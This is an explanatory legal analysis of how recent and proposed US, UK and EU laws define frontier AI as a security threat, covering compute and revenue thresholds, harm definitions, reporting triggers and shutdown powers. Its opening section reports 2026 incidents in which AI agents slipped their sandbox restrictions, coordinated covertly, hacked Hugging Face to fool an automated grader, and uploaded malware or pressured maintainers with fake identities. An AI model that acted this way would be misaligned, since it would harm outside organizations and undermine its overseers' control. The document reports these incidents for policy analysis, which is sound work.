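# How the law defines advanced AI systems as national security threats

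## The 2026 break-ins and the parts of a legal definition

Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have passed or proposed laws that treat frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, as a possible danger to the public or the state. Each law defines these models differently. Some deal with misuse by people, such as a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot in making a biological weapon. Others deal with AI systems that do serious damage or escape their developer's control without being told to, a danger with much less precedent in security law. Many frontier models now work as AI agents, meaning that someone has set them up to take a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, with little human direction. In the summer of 2026, a series of break-ins by AI agents gave lawmakers real cases to test their wording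 against.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test was a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had to exploit a software weakness and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. Such evaluations are a form of structured testing, planned trials that show a developer what a model can do. OpenAI had lowered its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, traded messages, and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most of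 the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI has since quarantined that model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run or copy it.

The best count of the agents comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures are estimates. The investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied, covered only about a week of July, and used AI agents that they call unreliable for much of the reading.

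The agents' motive is a little less settled. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described models so fixed on passing the test that they went looking for the solutions in Hugging Face's database, and its August account still names looking up solutions as a main reason for the attack. METR concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had been given impossible tasks and had already worked out the answers by a shortcut. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they wanted a way to fool it. OpenAI describes the same mistaken belief and adds that the effort did not improve the agents' scores. METR's reading seems the better one, since it explains why agents that already had an answer kept going for days. In both accounts, the agents did not set out to hurt Hugging Face,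 and no person told them to attack it. Some agents did notice the problem, and one wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, but the attack continued.

The dates matter for law because a duty to report an incident starts at a particular moment. The attack on Hugging Face peaked on July 11 and 12. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name its owner. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company disclosed the incident publicly the next day. It published its full findings on August 26, the same day as METR, and called the incident a "warning shot". But in late May, one OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled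 a related security incident on July 5 did not know what those signs meant.

### The incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in test records its first search had missed. In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic explained that all four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that concerns Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed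 it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In July, Anthropic called these events closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger signs that the targets were real, and the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and "recklessness". It found no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. In criminal law, recklessness is roughly the state of mind of a person who knows of an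 unjustified risk and takes it anyway, but Anthropic is using the word to describe a tendency in a model's behavior, not to find any person guilty.

The third set of events took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, using several invented human identities to press a maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. It published the report on August 4, according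 to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

For legal purposes, "AI escaping" does not describe all three events, because only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier around them. Anthropic's models used access left open by accident, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. A law written around escape would therefore cover the OpenAI event and perhaps neither of the others, even though agents in all three targeted outsiders who had not consented.

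### Why security law fits these events badly

Lawmakers have usually built security law around a hostile person, a hostile state or a dangerous item. Hacking statutes apply to a person with the required mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor has to prove. Rules on trade and investment apply to a foreign adversary, meaning a foreign government or person that US rules list as hostile to national security. Export controls and weapons laws cover listed items.

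None of these describes the July 2026 break-ins very well. The agents belonged to an American company that had no quarrel with Hugging Face and helped clean up afterward, and no foreign government was involved. The closest fit is the dangerous item, and American officials have already treated some models that way. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the congressman cited two Anthropic models whose hacking ability had led the Commerce Department to restrict access under its export-control powers. But export controls govern who may receive an item, and OpenAI's research model was still in its maker's possession.

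OpenAI's description of dangerous actions "that no human directed" is true with a qualification, because people did direct the agents to hack something. They also lowered the safeguards and set tasks that could not be solved, though not deliberately. At Anthropic the instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, and at AISI nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. A court would therefore have a good deal of human conduct to examine, but no person chose the victim. Existing criminal law may or may not cover such events, but a drafter who wants to cover them cannot simply assume a criminal who picks a target, and in AISI's case the operator was the state itself.

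### How loosely the law uses "national security"

The phrase "national security" does little to limit a legal definition, because American law gives it no single meaning. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which governs secret evidence in criminal trials, defines it as national defense and foreign relations. Under the statute on screening foreign investment, the phrase also includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and finance whose failure would seriously harm the country. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the basis for tariffs on steel, goes further and directs the president to consider the country's economic welfare. The Supreme Court read the phrase more narrowly in *Cole v. Young* (1956), a case about the dismissal of a federal food and drug inspector. It held that "national security" covered only activities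 directly concerned with the nation's safety, as distinct from the general welfare. But the Court was interpreting one statute, and Congress can use the phrase more broadly in others.

British law is even looser. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, the job of protecting national security. It doesn't define the term but lists examples of threats, including espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers, and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. The National Security Act 2023 doesn't define "national security" either, and several of its offenses depend on the equally open phrase "safety or interests of the United Kingdom". In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated what serves national security as largely a question of judgment and policy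 for ministers to decide.

These formulas neither exclude nor clearly include an AI system that acts without a hostile person behind it, and the British examples all seem to involve someone acting with a purpose. A minister could probably call the Hugging Face break-in a national security matter and survive a challenge in court. But a company can learn very little from that about what it must do beforehand, which is why the newer texts spell out their own definitions.

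### The four parts of a threat definition

A legal definition of a threat has four parts, which drafters often scatter across a text. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, has all four.

The coverage clause determines which systems or companies the law applies to. Lieu and Moran's bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Ted Lieu. Other texts set a threshold for the total FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, used in training. OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage, was never for sale, so a clause limited to released products would not have covered it.

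The next part of a definition is the harm, which some drafters measure in deaths or dollars. Others name a kind of event, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Lieu and Moran's bill targets catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face break-in was minor by any count of deaths. It is alarming mainly for what it suggests about the next break-in, which a test based on past damage cannot measure.

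The trigger is the event or finding that activates a duty or power. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including model weights. If such a duty had applied in 2026 and the trigger had been the first unauthorized access to the internet, OpenAI's reporting period would have started in May. If the trigger had been responsible staff understanding what had happened, the period would have started on July 20, after the attack was over. People outside the company could therefore learn of an incident nearly two months later under one law than under another, even if both laws defined harm identically.

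Last, someone has to decide that the definition is met, and that decision has to have legal consequences. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the Department of Homeland Security would decide, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department could order a company to slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it off. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

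The importance of this last part is clearest in comparison with a proposal that has a much milder consequence. Latta's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposes a long definition of an AI security risk for use in antitrust law, which restrains competitors from acting together. The amendment would let rival companies share warnings about such a risk, or agree to delay a release because of it, without breaking antitrust rules. The companies themselves would initially judge whether a risk met the definition. They would have to prove their good faith if someone sued, and the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission could ask a court to stop them. They would also have to notify both in advance of any agreed delay. A broad definition does limited damage in such a law because the worst likely result is that some companies collude on the pretext of safety. In a shutdown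 law, the same definition would let an official shut down a lawful product based on a disputable reading. Whether a definition of AI risk is too broad therefore depends on what it is used for.

### Bills, amendments, statutes and regulations

The texts also differ in legal force. A bill is a proposal before a legislature and binds nobody. It becomes a statute once the legislature has passed it and the head of state or government, or a state governor, has approved it. An amendment is a proposed change to a bill; in the British Parliament, an amendment that would add a whole new provision is called a new clause. In American and British usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency or minister makes under a power granted by statute. An EU regulation, by contrast, is itself legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council of member states normally adopt together and which applies directly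 in every member country. The EU AI Act is a regulation of this kind, so it is much closer to a statute than to an agency rule. The Code of Practice that accompanies it is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the act.

Lawyers and lobbyists already discuss the wording of the Latta amendment, though it is far from becoming law. Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, submitted it in June 2026, before the break-in. It would amend H.R. 8800, the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, whose text is labeled "Rules Committee Print 119–33". Members of the House offered more than 800 amendments to that bill. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists Latta's as number 581, with the status "Submitted". The committee cleared 320 amendments for a floor vote, according to the Congressional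 Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and those carry the label "Made in Order". The House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 without ever voting on Latta's text.

Latta tried again the next day, July 23, with a stand-alone bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Its eight cosponsors include Lieu and Moran, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. A Senate version appeared the same day, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The Kill Switch Act also appeared that day, as did a House bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The defense bill was not yet law in late July. The Senate has its own version, and an attempt to limit debate on whether to take it up failed on July 14, according to the Congressional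 Research Service.

### The main texts

Three of the texts below, the two superintelligence bills and new clause 12, began as proposals. They concern superintelligence (broadly, AI that exceeds people in most intellectual tasks) or the emergency powers a government might want against very advanced systems.

| Text | Sponsor or maker | Kind and date | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Senator Scott Wiener | State statute, signed September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
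| New York RAISE Act | State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores | State statute, signed December 2025 | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council, on a European Commission proposal | EU regulation, adopted June 2024 | In force since August 1, 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement of those duties since August 2, 2026 |
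| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts convened by the European Commission | Voluntary code, July 10, 2025 | Published and open for companies to sign |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | US Senate bill, September 29, 2025 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | US House bill, July 23, 2026 | Introduced |
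| Secure A.I. Development Act | Senator Mark Warner | US Senate bill; date not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Latta amendment | Representatives Robert Latta and George Whitesides | Amendment to H.R. 8800, June 18, 2026 | Submitted, never put to a House vote; stand-alone bills H.R. 9914 and S. 5105 introduced July 23, 2026 |
| New clause 12, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not confirmed | Proposed amendment to a UK government bill of November 12, 2025 | Not confirmed |
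| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Not confirmed | UK bill; date not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not confirmed | US bill; date not confirmed | Not confirmed |

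## Which AI systems the definitions cover

Drafters have mostly defined dangerous AI systems by the amount of computation used to train them, by the money involved, or by what they can do. Computation and money are fairly easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Capability is much closer to what worries lawmakers, but someone has to measure it, and the American texts disagree about who should.

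### Counting operations

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and counts the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts an existing model). The Senate bill doesn't mention this later training. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth as much, and presumes that models above it pose systemic risk. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

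A fixed compute threshold is useful because a company knows before it starts training whether it will cross it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" in its comments on a draft California policy report, but recommended combining them with capability tests. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no capability test, and Senator Mark Warner's bill, described below, has no compute threshold. The EU act comes closest to combining the two.

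A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in two years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the Senate bill's threshold and only just above the European one. The estimate is old and the current rate may be quite different, but any steady improvement will eventually bring equally capable models below a fixed threshold.

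A quicker way to stay below the computing threshold is distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model's own training may need very little computation. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no equivalent provision.

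### Pricing the computation

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) measures computation in dollars. Its $100 million threshold for "covered technology" is based on what the computing power would cost at "the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States", which the secretary of homeland security determines. The threshold doesn't depend on what the company actually paid, so a laboratory that owns its chips can't stay below it by reporting only its electricity bill.

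The effect of this wording depends heavily on the price of renting chips. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, in a large training run. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is about a month on 100,000 chips. The run costs $100 million at $1.44 per chip-hour but $69 million at $1, and at the lower price the Kill Switch Act would not cover the resulting model, even though the model is the same.

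| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

In 2025, cloud companies commonly rented out the H100 for $2 to $3 an hour. At those rates, the House bill would cover smaller training runs than the Senate bill. But the cost of a run also depends on chip speed, and newer chips do more work per hour. A chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second finishes the same run in about 28 million hours. Even at $3.50 an hour, that run costs $97 million, just under the threshold.

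Two trends weaken the dollar test over time. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model needs fewer of them. Only the second trend weakens a count of operations, so the House bill's dollar test would become outdated faster than the Senate bill's operation count if nobody updated either.

The phrase "prevailing market price" also gives the secretary considerable discretion. Cloud companies charge much less under a long contract than by the hour, and prices differ by type of chip. The bill doesn't specify which date's prices to use. If the secretary applied each year's price to existing models, a model could be subject to the law in 2027 but not in 2028. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, avoided this by using prices at the start of training. "Developed" is broader than "trained", so it could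 include failed experiments and the computing used to generate training data, which might put a system over $100 million even if its final training run cost much less.

### The revenue test

The Kill Switch Act also requires $500 million in revenue from the technology itself in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' earnings. SB 53 uses the same figure to identify the large developers that have its heaviest duties, but it counts a company's revenue from all sources. The difference matters for a company like Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. Some of that money surely depends on Meta's AI models, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't say how to calculate the amount.

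Revenue is a poor test of danger, though a reasonable test of who can afford to comply. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would fall outside the House bill, and so would a company in its first year of selling a very capable model, at least until the following January. But the bill covers companies that operate or incorporate a covered system as well as those that develop one, so a cloud business could qualify by selling access to a model that somebody else trained.

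### Warner's capability test

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* defines a frontier model without reference to computation or revenue, as one that performs very well, or "could be modified" to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. This closely follows President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But Biden's order applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and only if they could already perform such tasks or could "easily" be modified to do so. Warner's bill drops both limits. With enough money and effort, a skilled team could probably make a great many ordinary models dangerous, so the definition could be very broad.

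An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would have to narrow the definition. The Commerce Department would set up the board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. The heads of NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) would each choose members. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would obtain Top Secret clearances and decide by majority vote. The board would mainly develop technical evaluations to determine which capabilities, alone or in combination, amount to high performance at dangerous tasks.

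The board would not test each new model, however. A provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and any software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. If NIST's director found that a provider had not done this, the attorney general could seek a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after giving the provider seven days to comply.

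A provider has to know that its model is a frontier model before it owes the government access, but it can only know this by testing the model first. The provider would therefore make the initial judgment itself, using the board's criteria once they exist. The bill sets deadlines for establishing the board and for its first meeting, but not for finishing the criteria. A compute threshold would help because companies could use it to determine which models they must test.

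Warner's definition handles groups of models better than a count of operations does. It includes a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models", so a group could qualify even if none of its models would alone. The EU act has separate rules for models and systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a model as essentially a set of weights and a system as a particular setup that uses it, and considers the distinction somewhat artificial. The July break-ins support that criticism, since what hundreds of agents did together at Hugging Face depended on their tools and message board as well as on the weights.

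### The executive order of June 2026

While Congress considered bills, the president introduced his own capability test. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026) created the category of "covered frontier model" without publicly defining it. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for the category. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models meet that threshold. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organizations that get it early to strengthen their defenses.

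Read literally, the order covers only hacking. A model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet its threshold. The order also states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already been arranging voluntary tests with five developers (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), but the new order gave the NSA the power to designate models.

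The administration finished the accompanying framework in early August. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), but people who attended White House briefings described its contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That seems wider than the order's focus on hacking, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In a September 9 report, also titled *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), a source summarized the government's definition for companies as "you know what I mean". Officials had not let companies photograph the document, so some were working from memory.

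Publishing the exact tests would help a company train a model to fall just short of the benchmark, and might show attackers which abilities the government fears most, but keeping the benchmark classified makes errors hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the tests. Warner's bill would instead have its board set the criteria, the NSA receive the model, and NIST's director look for violations.

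It is doubtful that the reviews are voluntary in practice. According to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on June 12, ten days after the order. By the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order gives officials no power to block a release, so any compulsion must come from another source, such as the export controls that Representative Lieu mentioned when he introduced his bill. The definition is vague, but it could have serious consequences for developers.

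### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Most of these tests apply around the time of release, so they may not cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Warner's 21-day period is counted back from the model's introduction into commerce, so it would apparently never begin for a purely internal model. The executive order's wording is slightly broader, since developers may ask about models "under development". But the 30-day review comes before a planned release, and Axios reported in August that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

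The British proposal has the clearest gap, because it doesn't cover internal models, which only the developer's staff can use. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, contains no compute, cost or capability threshold, and almost any AI system would satisfy its basic definition. But it also requires a catastrophic risk and a system that is "used or deployed", which means that a data centre's system is available to a substantial number of individuals in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. An internal model is available to neither group. The minister's power to close the whole data centre doesn't cover internal models either, because it depends on an emergency involving a system that is "used or deployed" in the same sense.

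The clause would also impose preparatory duties on data centres that companies use for training. An operator might therefore have to install emergency shutdown equipment, even though the minister could not order a shutdown in response to an internal model. A laboratory could bring its model within the clause by giving electricity or water companies a preview, but this would depend on the laboratory choosing to share the model.

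The Kill Switch Act is less clear about unreleased models. Its definition of covered technology does not require release, so an internal model qualifies if its computing cost enough. But an entity is covered only if it makes the technology available to third parties, so the bill does not apply to a laboratory with no public product, whatever it has built. OpenAI sells access to some of its models, and those sales could make it a covered entity. It would then have to maintain a shutdown capability for "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could easily include an unreleased research model.

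OpenAI could reply that the House bill refers to "such technology" throughout the definition of a covered entity, so the same system must be in operation, on offer and earning the $500 million. That reading is possible, but the broader one seems better. Under the narrow reading, every new model would be exempt until the year after it had earned $500 million, and a bill about catastrophic risk would miss the newest systems. The bill's heavy daily penalties would give a company a strong reason to contest the broader reading, but a drafter could settle the matter with one sentence.

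Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closer to covering unreleased models. It counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, and it requires every developer to take part in the Energy Department's testing program and hand over weights and code on request. But the bill covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". OpenAI could argue that its research model was not for such use, and the government could answer that a company uses research models to build the products it sells.

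SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, whether or not the model has been released. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Axios reported in September that state laws still fail to cover the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the reason in California is probably how SB 53 defines an incident. The EU act gives regulators less reach because its duties apply when a company places a model on the market. Its preamble generally excludes a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

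A more thorough solution is to cover companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating the large developers at the frontier, mainly because this would help governments understand risks that are still uncertain. Such a law would still need a threshold, perhaps a company's yearly spending on AI research. But once a company had crossed it, duties could apply to everything the company built, whether or not a particular model was for sale. However, a small company with an unusually dangerous model might not be covered. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September also deals with companies' conduct, though it is not a law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

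### Open-weight models

The White House framework excludes open models, whose weights their developers publish, even though anyone can run them, alter them and remove their safeguards. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The government could therefore review a closed model in advance but not an open model with the same abilities, although a developer can withdraw only the closed one after release. The exclusion may be partly practical, because many leading open models are Chinese. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting the government's good graces, which "China doesn't care about".

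Hawley and Blumenthal's bill treats an open-source release as a form of deployment, which is illegal until the developer complies with the testing program. Warner's bill has no exemption for open weights either, and its phrase "could be modified" describes them especially well. His seven-day remedy requires the provider to withdraw the model from commerce, which a provider of open weights cannot fully do because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

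The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". In both named examples, the model stays on the company's servers, so offering its weights for download probably doesn't count as a "similar mechanism". If so, the bill would cover a cloud company that earned $500 million by hosting a model, but not a developer that only published the same model's weights. When updating the definitions, however, the secretary is directed to consider how companies make weights available.

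### Who may move the line

The texts differ in who can update their definitions. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director, must revise the definitions of covered systems and covered companies by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters. These revisions could fix much of the problem caused by falling chip prices, and perhaps close the gap for unreleased models. They would also let the official who can order a shutdown decide who is subject to such orders, and the bill sets no minimum or maximum for a revised threshold.

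Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Congress can already change any statute, so the secretary's power is little more than a formal way to suggest changes. Similarly, in California, a state department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

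LawAI recommends choosing a capable body to update the definition and giving it the information and expertise it needs. The NSA is a strong candidate by that standard, since it knows a lot about hacking and sees some models before release. But under the executive order, it could also raise or lower the threshold without a vote or public notice, so a company outside the briefings might not learn that its next model was now covered.

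## What kinds and amounts of harm count as a security threat

Drafters describe the harm in two main ways. Some list kinds of danger, such as help with a biological weapon. Others set a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. They also disagree about whether the harm must already have happened, which affects how early a government can act.

### The six risks in the Latta amendment

The fullest list is in Representative Latta's proposed antitrust exemption for companies that warn each other about dangerous AI. The proposal defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as the potential for AI to do any of six things, at any stage from development to release. The amendment's heading mentions frontier models, but the definition applies to AI in general, with no threshold for computation or capability.

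The item on weapons covers AI that could "substantially facilitate" the making or use of offensive cyber weapons or of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is mostly about people who misuse a system, such as a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, but an agent that wrote attack software on its own initiative would also fit the wording. A separate item covers hostile states (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) that steal AI or build and use their own in a way that significantly threatens national security.

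The amendment also lists two security risks that come from the AI system itself. The first is AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or stop it. The second is AI that autonomously improves itself or other AI, but only if this creates "a reasonable risk" of help with weapons, damage to infrastructure or loss of oversight.

The last two items apply regardless of where the danger comes from. AI that could disrupt critical infrastructure counts if the disruption would probably have a significant impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety, whether a criminal, a foreign army or a malfunctioning agent is responsible. The vulnerability item covers models that outsiders could use without permission, copy, distill through mass querying, or tamper with, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden flaw that an attacker can use later). Such a weakness counts if exploiting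 it would create a substantial risk of help with weapons, infrastructure damage, loss of oversight or dangerous self-improvement, or if it would benefit a hostile state.

Because some items refer to others, the list can cover quite remote dangers. A model counts if someone who stole it could create a substantial risk of self-improvement that creates a reasonable risk of help with a weapon. If each step had a 10 percent chance, the chance of weapons help would be 1 percent even after a successful theft. The amendment doesn't specify whether a 10 percent risk is "substantial" or "reasonable".

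The Senate version, from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, tightens some of this wording. It requires a "substantial" risk from self-improvement, which is clearer because a "reasonable risk" can mean one worth taking. It also drops "national economic security" from the infrastructure item. An outage that stopped card payments for a week but hurt nobody would clearly qualify under Latta's text, but under the Senate's it would probably qualify only if it affected "security" in some other sense.

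Listing all these dangers together creates a problem when reducing one increases another. The Senate bill would let the attorney general seek to stop a joint delay that is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Suppose three American companies agree to postpone a model they may not be able to control. The delay lowers the risk from that model, but the attorney general could argue that it gives a Chinese laboratory time to build a more dangerous one. Both dangers are on the list, and the bill provides no method for weighing them against each other.

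*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. A long list suits that aim, because companies may need to discuss a danger before they know how serious it is. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defense bill.

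### Minimum numbers of deaths and dollars

Most of the American texts that set a number follow California's. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of a certain amount of harm from a single incident. The developer's work on a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

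- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same numbers and the same three behaviors. The federal FRONTIER Act does too, but it adds cyber weapons and words the weapons item differently. The AI Kill Switch Act sets much lower minimums, but they apply to harm that has already occurred.

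| Text | People | Money | Link between AI and harm | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, not counting lost share value | "materially contribute" | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | "materially contribute" | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | "materially contribute" | No |
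| AI Kill Switch Act, one of four triggers | At least 10 dead | At least $100 million in economic damages | "causes" | Yes |
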